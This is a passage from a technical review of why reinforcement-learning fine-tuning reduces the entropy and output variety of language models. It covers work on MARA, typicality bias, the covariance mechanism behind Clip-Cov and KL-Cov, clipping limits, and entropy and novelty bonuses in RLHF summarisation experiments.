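The equation describes where training would end, but training can lose more variety on the way there. Sinha and colleagues, whose formula for the expected update makes common responses gain faster than rare ones, apply the same reasoning to responses of equal quality. Suppose that the policy writes the familiar repair 75% of the time, the unusual one 5% and a botched one 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and that there is no KL penalty. Both good repairs have an advantage of 0.2, but the push on each is its advantage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.15 for the familiar one and only 0.01 for the unusual one. If training follows this formula until botched repairs are down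 to 1%, the familiar repair is about 70 times as likely as the unusual one, up from 15 times. The unusual repair has dropped from 5% to 1.4%, although it was correct every time.

Sinha and colleagues write that this collapse does not depend on unequal rewards. But under their equation, if every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the response probabilities do not change. The probabilities of the good responses can diverge only when a worse response is also present.

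### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to cancel the old preference by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses above the threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable and calls it the anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

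Good responses that are rarer under the reference model get a higher reward, with the difference set exactly so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, the unusual spreadsheet repair would get 0.1 × ln 15 = 0.27 more reward than the familiar one. Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which the model was more likely to write from the start. With MARA, many runs wrote both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

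The test closest to RLHF used a reward model to train a small chat model on real user prompts. MARA scored higher than two standard algorithms on a second reward model not used in training. The better of two MARA versions also produced more functionally distinct answers per prompt, an average of 4.6 compared with 3.9 or 4.0 for the standard algorithms, but semantic spread did not improve and stayed below that of the untrained model. In a third test, on drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules on average, and the overall range of structures was about the same.

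MARA also depends on the threshold. It treats every response above the threshold as equally good, so if the reward model overrates a strange response enough to pass it, MARA promotes that response because the reference model gives it a low probability.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often that outcome appeared among the samples, so the policy settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. On an artificial grid with several equally good targets, this spread the policy over all of them, while a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus settled on one. The method suits reward models less well, because adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores should not affect the policy, but it would change these proportions. Even with the scores of 0.6 and 0.8 from the spreadsheet example, the policy would still hedge 43% of the time.

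In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) instead change how the penalty measures distance from the starting policy. They report that this preserved a broad range of solutions in mathematics and database queries and improved accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues expect the type of divergence to matter less than the size of the penalty coefficient β and the relative scale of rewards and reference probabilities.

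### Raters who prefer familiar text

The discussion so far takes the rewards as given, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people's judgements themselves favour the familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and trust what is easy to process. If raters do the same, a reward model that perfectly predicts their judgements will also learn this *typicality bias*.

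Zhang and colleagues model the reward as a response's true quality plus α · log π_ref, where a positive α means that raters prefer text that is more probable under a base model. To estimate α, they used a public dataset in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Under the preference formula, an α of 0.57 means that a response whose words are on average 2.7 times as probable would win about 64% of comparisons.

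Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though. More probable text may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The result establishes that raters favour typical text, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This changes the odds between responses of equal true quality. At a power of 1.5, for example, odds of 15 to 1 become 58 to 1. The α estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057, so typicality bias matters most when the KL penalty is already weak. The power is 1.06 when β is 0.1, which is hardly noticeable,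 and 1.57 when β is 0.01.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could give, so the probabilities may contribute little to the gain.

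Either way, a different request brings back answers that the model rarely gives when asked for a single answer, so prompting can evidently recover some of the missing variety. This qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the loss can't be repaired after training, since they tested only the removal of reasoning.

### Less varied answers and less exploration

All these studies measure the variety of a model's answers after training or between stages, whereas exploration refers to the responses the policy tried during training. Variety and exploration often decline together, but a policy that tries many approaches, learns which is best and then always uses it has explored well even though its final answers have no variety.

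The Olmo 3 results show that a model can lose variety without good responses becoming harder to find. Supervised fine-tuning cut the Think model's semantic spread on algebra problems from 0.146 to 0.054, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 76% to 79%. The share also rose on geometry, from 50% to 60%, and on HumanEval, from 14% to 96%. On these tasks the narrower model was the better starting point for exploration, because much of the base model's variety consisted of failed attempts. On TruthfulQA the share fell from 29% to 22%, so there the narrowing removed correct answers that later training might have found.

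The remedies divide in the same way. Asking a finished model for five answers gives users more choice but does not change the policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could also use these prompts to generate responses during training, so that the policy learns from them. An entropy bonus that developers switch off before training ends may help the policy find a better response, but the policy may still end up producing only that response. MARA and the method of Sinha and colleagues act during training and can keep a rare good response from disappearing once the policy has produced it, but neither can reward a response that is never sampled.

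## Reasoning models: why entropy falls during training

Researchers have measured entropy most closely in reasoning models, which train on mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers. A correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The policy updates work in much the same way as in RLHF, but the reward doesn't depend on human judgement, and the runs show how entropy behaves when the reward is accurate.

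In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell almost to zero early in training and that accuracy levelled off at about the same time. Later experiments support their mathematical explanation of why entropy falls, but experiments from 2026 cast doubt on their argument that running out of entropy limits accuracy.

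### A formula linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. By default they used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800 these shares had reached 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two thirds of training.

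A single formula fitted all their runs:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at an entropy of 0.1. Entropy cannot go below zero, so accuracy could never exceed b − a, which is 50% here.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model. They concluded that a model gains reward by losing entropy, until it has none left, but cautioned that other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data.

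As training makes correct answers more probable, accuracy rises and entropy falls. The two would therefore move together even if neither affected the other, so a close fit between them does not show that low entropy stops accuracy from rising.

### When an update lowers entropy

A language model computes its token probabilities from raw numbers called *logits*. Suppose that an update changes each token's logit by η·A, where A is the token's advantage and η is the learning rate. Cui and colleagues show that entropy then changes by approximately

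−η · Cov(log π, A),

where π is the token's probability and the covariance is over the tokens the policy might produce. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls.

A choice between two tokens shows how entropy can fall or rise. The policy picks one token 90% of the time and the other 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. The right token earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and η is 0.1.

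| | Common token is right | Rare token is right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the common token | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of the rare token | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Covariance | +0.198 | −0.198 |
| Common token's probability after the update | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Entropy after the update | 0.306 | 0.345 |

The basic policy-gradient update also multiplies each advantage by the token's probability. In this example, that makes the change in entropy about a fifth as large, but the direction is the same.

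The rise in entropy is temporary. If the rare token keeps earning more reward, entropy climbs to 0.69 when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls as the formerly rare token becomes the more likely one. Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, entropy ends near zero whether the policy settles on the token it already preferred or switches to the rare one. Low entropy at the end of training therefore doesn't show whether the policy explored.

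In practice, the covariance is mostly positive because a trained language model's likely answers tend to be right. Cui and colleagues measured it while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed above zero throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance was largest for easy problems, where the model was already confident and usually correct. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the formula on 44 pairs of successive saved copies of models from 11 further runs. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of the pairs.

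### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues first tried the standard remedies. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 or less had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy. The entropy bonus worked better in preliminary runs described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), where a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave better test results.

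Because an entropy bonus acts on every token, Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens that contributed most to the collapse. They gave each token in a batch the score

(log π − average log π) × (A − average A),

and the average of these scores is the covariance. At the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

In the two-token example where the common token is correct, the common token scores 0.02 and the rare one scores 1.78. The rare token makes up a tenth of the samples but contributes 90% of the covariance. Much of the fall in entropy therefore comes from lowering the probability of a rare, incorrect token.

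*Clip-Cov* leaves a few high-scoring tokens out of the update:

1. It calculates the score of every token in the batch.
2. It finds the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, far above the average.
3. It picks some of these at random, up to 0.02% of the batch.
4. It updates the policy on all the other tokens.

*KL-Cov* ranks the tokens by score and selects the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model. These tokens stay in the update, but KL-Cov adds a penalty on them if the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. The usual KL penalty instead keeps the policy close to the reference model.

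Cui and colleagues compared both methods with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They also tried GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of good tokens rise further in each round. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests and separate results for two years of AIME, a difficult American competition with 30 problems.

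| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO with higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 22.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 30.8% |

KL-Cov beat plain GRPO on all seven tests. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on one of them at both model sizes, although Cui and colleagues write that both methods improved on all of them. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more good solutions to find.

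These results also weaken the case for a ceiling. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did, which should have lowered accuracy according to the fitted formula. Accuracy rose instead, so b − a applies to runs without intervention and is not a limit of the model itself. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

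### How clipping limits change entropy

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. To keep the policy from moving too far, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. With the usual limits of 0.2, GRPO stops reinforcing a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops suppressing a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%.

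The limits are 20% in each direction, but they mostly affect rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it to 108%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. At that rate, it would need about 22 batches to get to 50%, compared with 16 if the limit were 28%. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by slowing the rise of rare good tokens. The lower limit raises entropy, because it protects a rare token once its probability has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, whereas a common token would have to fall from 90% to 72% before the limit applied.

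*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for policies that strongly favour one token at each step, as language models usually do. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

Park and colleagues then trained models on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Some of the entropy loss in ordinary training may therefore come from the clipping rule rather than from learning which answers are right.

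With real rewards, removing the upper limit increased the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. Average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, so the extra entropy helped the model solve more problems within 32 attempts without making it more reliable on a single attempt. Removing the lower limit reduced the share of problems solved to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%.

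The number of updates per batch also affects how quickly entropy changes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied this number from one to four. More updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster with a higher upper limit. The reward on training problems went up, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point.

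These two effects help explain why entropy collapses under GRPO but not under some related algorithms. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO, which uses each batch for only one update, lost considerably less. DAPO and GSPO also kept more entropy than GRPO. DAPO reuses batches but allows probabilities to rise by up to 28% and fall by only up to 20%. GSPO limits the change in the probability of a whole response, also with more room to rise than to fall.

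Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding errors affected entropy. Much training software stores probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability look slightly too large on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. When the researchers corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise format, entropy under DAPO rose on a task where it had collapsed. They suggest that rounding errors caused some reported cases of entropy collapse.

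### Does low entropy limit accuracy?

Low entropy could plausibly stop learning, because nearly identical responses earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a case of this in a model trained on its example solutions 5.8 times over before reinforcement learning. Versions with different amounts of this training could all solve about 90% of problems within 64 attempts. But between steps 50 and 200 of reinforcement learning, the share of problems the overtrained model solved within ten attempts fell from 53% to 18%.

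*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a plateau that fits the same explanation. GRPO's test score stopped rising at about step 175, when its entropy was nearly zero, while a method that adjusted its entropy control during training kept improving. However, a run with an ordinary entropy bonus levelled off at about the same step, even though its entropy fluctuated widely.

Petrenko and colleagues found that total entropy over a run predicted final accuracy better than final entropy did. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while a drop in the last few steps made little difference. This makes sense if entropy matters mainly while the policy is still finding good responses. The relationship was stronger for tasks that required operating several apps than for competition mathematics, on which they suspect the models had already been trained extensively.

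Other experiments show that entropy alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. Jin and colleagues adjusted an entropy bonus throughout training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than without the bonus, so the improvement did not require entropy to fall. Across seven tests, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on programming to +0.63 on following instructions.

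Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes. One of them, a GRPO variant called GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its results on the MATH-500 test were nearly as good as GRPO's when the model gave one answer, but worse when it had 64 attempts:

| Model | 3B, one answer | 3B, 64 attempts | 7B, one answer | 7B, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
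| Before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

A model can therefore have almost no entropy and still answer well, though it may have lost some alternative solutions.

The same study includes a run in which Clip-Cov failed. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% 400 steps later, and it never recovered. (The results table gives 72.8% for the earlier step, but accuracy collapsed either way.) Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required form dropped from 95% to 1%. Once almost every response failed, the rewards were all zero, so the policy had no signal to learn from. Clip-Cov could not help, because without differences in reward there were no high-covariance tokens to leave out. Yu and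 colleagues trained each model only once, so the failure doesn't show how often Clip-Cov breaks down.

They argue that total entropy, like the variety measured in Olmo 3, reflects both errors and alternative correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise fails in eight equally common ways. The entropy over these ten outcomes is 2.08. If training removes all the failures and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 0.69 and the model has lost nothing useful. If one method also disappears, entropy falls to zero. A researcher who logs only total entropy can't tell the harmless first drop from the loss of a method. In all 12 trained models, failed responses had higher entropy per token than successful ones, so some fall in entropy is to be expected as a model learns to avoid mistakes.

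Other measurements can help diagnose a failing run. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recalls finding no book or paper that explained what to do after a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30 of training. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of responses. The last two would have revealed the Clip-Cov failure, in which responses hit the length limit and almost every reward was zero.

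### Turner and Einhorn's case against the update rule

Turner and Einhorn argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the usual update can reinforce the same action without limit. In their example, a model continues the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The baseline, an estimate of the average reward, starts at zero and jumps to the latest reward after each attempt. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

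| Word tried | Baseline | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

The probability of "wedding" rises every time the model switches words, so it approaches 100% even though "party" also earns a reward. Turner and Einhorn add that the rule penalises any new response that scores below the current average, which discourages exploration.

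A proposed alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts the reward already expected from the chosen word instead of the overall average. The first time "wedding" is chosen, it gets an advantage of 1, and the first time "party" is chosen, it gets 0.5. After that, both rewards match the expected rewards, so the updates stop with the probability of "wedding" at 62%.

In this simple setting, the rule adds each response's reward to its starting logit once. The final policy is therefore proportional to π₀ · exp(r), where π₀ is the starting policy. This final policy is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1, and it has the same drawback. In the spreadsheet example, the model would still hedge 94% of the time after training. If each response's reward estimate moved only a fraction α of the way to the latest result, the total reinforcement would be r/α, and α would have the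 same effect as β.

The experimental support is thin. A tiny model trained with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, quickly learned the best strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When trained with ACTDE, the model kept mixing its moves, but results varied between trials, and the policy may have been drifting towards random choice. A planned comparison on pretrained language models failed because the models could not learn the text game.

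One reader objected that the swings in the table come from a poor estimate of the average reward, and that the definition of advantage is sound. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a crude estimate. The two-token example suggests that both were partly right. Its baseline is the exact average, so there are no swings, but the better token's advantage stays positive until its probability reaches 100%. A better baseline would therefore remove the swings without limiting the reinforcement, which comes from maximising average reward.

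Another objection was that a policy should sometimes settle on one action. A reader described a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for potentially injuring a colleague. Starting from equal probabilities, the ACTDE policy would keep choosing the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices. A third reader thought the real problem was acting greedily on too little experience, and pointed to the classic advice to keep exploring while becoming greedy in the long run.

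Turner wrote in a later note that new evidence had made RLHF look less responsible for the loss of variety in language models. The Olmo 3 measurements support this view, since most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

### From checked answers to people's judgements

The covariance result should carry over to RLHF because its derivation doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. If people prefer what the model already tends to write, as typicality bias suggests they do, likely responses will have high advantages and entropy will fall. The effects of clipping should also carry over wherever RLHF uses the same clipped updates.

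Learning may stall differently with a reward model than with a checker. A checker gives eight wrong answers the same reward of zero, but a reward model would rarely give eight hedged replies exactly the same score. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so scores between 0.59 and 0.61 would produce advantages as large as scores between 0 and 1. The policy would keep changing, but noise in the reward model might drive the changes.

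None of these experiments shows that the formula R = −a·e^H + b holds when people supply the feedback. Cui and colleagues chose problems with checkable answers to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. With a reward model, R could mean the predicted score or the true quality, and over-optimisation makes the two diverge. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are also riskier in that setting, because weakening the updates that suppress rare failures may preserve strange responses that the reward model overrates.

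In the closest parallel to RLHF, Petrenko and colleagues trained a model on one task and then on another, switching between competition mathematics and operating apps. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second task, while models trained with methods that preserved entropy continued to learn. This supports the argument by Christiano and colleagues that a policy needs more exploration when its reward will change. However, a new task is a bigger change than a revised set of preferences, and the rewards in both stages came from automatic checks. Summarisation experiments with the Pythia models have also tested entropy bonuses under a reward learned from preferences.

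## Summarisation with Pythia models: an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues moved RLHF from games to language models, they replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) reversed this change in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They used an entropy bonus and no KL penalty to train summarisation models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Many of the runs over-optimised, and the bonus does not explain why the others stayed stable.

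Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus is worth testing because the penalty discourages good responses that the reference model rarely generates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some developers have already dropped the penalty.

### Two reward formulas

Çağatan and Akgün started from SimPO, an offline method that trains a policy directly on pairs of responses, as DPO does, but without a reference model. Under an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α), so the reward for a response equals α log π plus a constant. In the preference formula the constant cancels, and the probability that people prefer A to B becomes

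σ(α log π(A) − α log π(B)).

SimPO fits the policy to people's choices in this way, after dividing each logarithm by the length of the response and adding a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün therefore interpret it as offline training with an entropy bonus. Since SimPO works well, they asked whether the same objective would work when the policy writes its own responses.

Çağatan and Akgün used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Stiennon and colleagues' TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each summary's reward with the average for other summaries of the same post. They then measured how often GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the trained model's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries. They call this training online because the policy keeps writing new summaries, but nobody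 judged those summaries and the reward model stayed fixed.

With the KL penalty, a summary earned

r − β(log π − log π_ref),

and with the entropy bonus it earned

r − (β/|y|) log π,

where r is the reward model's score and |y| is the number of tokens in the summary. The second formula pays the policy for writing summaries that it considers improbable.

Without the division by |y|, the bonus would reward length. If tokens have an average log probability of −1, then −log π is 20 for a 20-token summary and 50 for a 50-token one. At β = 0.05, the longer summary would get 1.5 more reward even if the extra words added nothing. Dividing by length gives both summaries the same bonus of 0.05. The KL penalty mostly avoids rewarding length because log π_ref falls along with log π as the text gets longer.

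### Results by model size and learning rate

The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and the entries for the entropy bonus apply to all six.

| Model | KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | stable | over-optimised | stable | – |
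| 2.8B | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| 6.9B | stable | over-optimised | stable | – |

At the lower learning rate, the 1B model improved on its supervised starting point, but it did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so small updates were evidently enough to keep it stable. The 2.8B model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

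In the 1B runs, the entropy term fell over time when training was stable and rose when the model over-optimised, so the policy received more of the bonus as its summaries got worse. Çağatan and Akgün also found that each update moved the policy only a little under the KL penalty, but that these movements grew under the entropy bonus, even in runs that looked healthy at first. Tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent the 2.8B model from failing.

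A rising entropy term could be a symptom of over-optimisation rather than a cause. To test this, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the term, so that the policy received more reward for summaries to which it assigned high probability. At the higher learning rate, where the bonus had failed, the 1B model trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 it performed comparably to the KL-penalised model. This suggests the bonus contributed to the failure at that size. The 2.8B model did not improve reliably with either sign, so the lack of a reference model probably mattered more there.

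The experiment also compared a fairly strong KL penalty with a weak entropy bonus. The KL coefficient of 0.05 applied to the log probability of the whole summary, while the entropy coefficient was divided by the summary's length in tokens. For a 40-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, comes to 0.0125, a quarter of the KL coefficient.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain why the 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. They studied a single task, used a language model as the judge, and describe their evidence about entropy as correlational.

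They also added the bonus to the reward, calculating it from the tokens the policy sampled. An entropy bonus is more often a separate term in the objective, calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The KL penalty was also part of the reward, which makes the comparison fairer, but a separate bonus might behave differently. In earlier experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that an entropy bonus could keep training stable, but only with the right coefficient and implementation. Even then, the bonus had no clear advantage over a KL penalty, so the paper recommended the penalty.

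### Why random text is poor exploration

An entropy bonus depends only on how probable a response is under the current policy. Suppose the policy has become as likely to write a strange summary as a sensible one, and both have 40 tokens and a log probability of −40. Under the reference model, the sensible summary also has a log probability of −40, but the strange one has −160. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty is zero for the sensible summary and 6 for the strange one. Because Çağatan and Akgün rescaled the reward model's scores to a typical spread of about 1, a penalty of 6 would outweigh almost any score. The entropy bonus is 0.05 for both summaries, so it does not steer the policy back towards sensible text.

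This matters more in a language model than in a game with a handful of actions. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model's vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens. Suppose the entropy bonus leaves each good choice 1,000 times as probable as each bad one. In a game with one good action and nine bad ones, the bad actions together get 0.9% of the probability. If 10 of the 150,000 tokens are good, the bad tokens together get 94%, although each of them is very improbable.

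*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* reports an artificial test with 100,000 actions. An entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. The bonus can also fail in language models. After training with a plain entropy bonus, a reasoning model in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) chose its first token almost uniformly, and many meaningless tokens had become as likely as sensible ones.

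Mistakes also accumulate over a long response. A random button press in Pong moves the paddle slightly, and the next press can correct it, but a wrong token stays in the text and affects everything after it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 50-token response avoids nonsense 95% of the time, and an 8,000-token response almost never does. As expected, Huang and colleagues found that small entropy bonuses improved accuracy on mathematics problems when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

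The Pythia summaries had at most 53 tokens, so accumulated nonsense is unlikely to be the main reason for those failures. A better explanation is that more randomness gives the policy more chances to write odd summaries that the reward model overrates, and the update then makes those summaries more probable.

Huang and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the randomness by calculating entropy only over plausible tokens, meaning the most probable ones that together make up 99% of the probability at each step. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with responses rated by GPT-4, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A plain entropy bonus slightly lowered the average reward score, from 3.24 to 3.19 for the smaller model and from 2.88 to 2.87 for the larger. The restricted bonus raised it to 3.88 and 3.03. However, these scores came from the same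 reward model used to train the policy, and there was no KL penalty, so part of the gain could be over-optimisation.

### Paying for novelty

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the KL penalty and added a novelty bonus, which rewarded the policy for reaching unfamiliar text rather than for being random. The idea comes from game-playing agents that receive extra reward for reaching situations they cannot yet predict.

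The method calculates novelty after every token:

1. The reference model turns the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. A small network receives these numbers and the next token, and predicts what the numbers will be once that token has been added.
3. The size of the prediction error becomes the novelty bonus, unless the token was the one the policy considered most probable. In that case the bonus is zero.
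4. The small network then trains on the correct answer, so similar text earns less the next time.

About 20% of tokens qualified for a bonus. Like an optimism bonus, and unlike an entropy bonus, it shrinks with experience.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR summaries and UltraFeedback instructions with two of Google's Gemma models and two of Meta's Llama models. They sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts and measured variety in wording by the share of distinct phrases, and variety in meaning by how similar the responses were. Ordinary RLHF produced less variety than supervised fine-tuning, and the table shows how much of that loss the novelty bonus restored on TL;DR.

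| Model | Lost variety in wording restored | Lost variety in meaning restored | Reward score, ordinary RLHF → with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02 → 2.02 |
| Llama 1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14 → 1.17 |
| Llama 3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33 → 3.49 |

The entropy bonus restored more variety in wording than in meaning, and very little of either in the largest model. A policy can earn the bonus by saying the same thing in an unusual way, which does little to help it discover a better strategy.

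The novelty bonus appears to do little harm to quality. On UltraFeedback, the reward score rose for two models and fell by 0.01 and 0.03 for the other two. These scores again came from the reward model used in training, but GPT-4 rated all four models higher with the novelty bonus on MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation. In a direct comparison of 50 TL;DR summaries from the Llama 3B model, GPT-4 preferred the novelty version 27 times and the ordinary one 23 times.

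The published examples include errors that averages can hide. One Reddit post was by a 23-year-old considering a master's degree in speech-language pathology. Of five summaries of it from the novelty-trained model, one contained the non-word "grearndschools" and another gave the person's interest as "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". Five summaries are too few to show how common such errors are, but both are the kind of improbable text that a novelty bonus can reward.

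Making every token eligible for the novelty bonus, instead of only some, left variety on TL;DR about the same but lowered Gemma 2B's reward score from 0.95 to 0.88.

Sun and colleagues also compared their novelty bonus with a method that combined an entropy term with rewards for responses that differed from one another. The combined method produced less variety on most measures. With Gemma 7B on TL;DR, it produced slightly more distinct phrases, but the reward score fell from 2.02 to 1.87. Because the method combined several rewards, the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy.

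### When either term helps

Developers have obtained strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that their importance depends heavily on context. Using them safely seems to require something else that keeps the policy close to sensible text.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, do this by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts and giving each its own coefficient. With α for the entropy bonus and β for the pull towards the reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to

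π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α).

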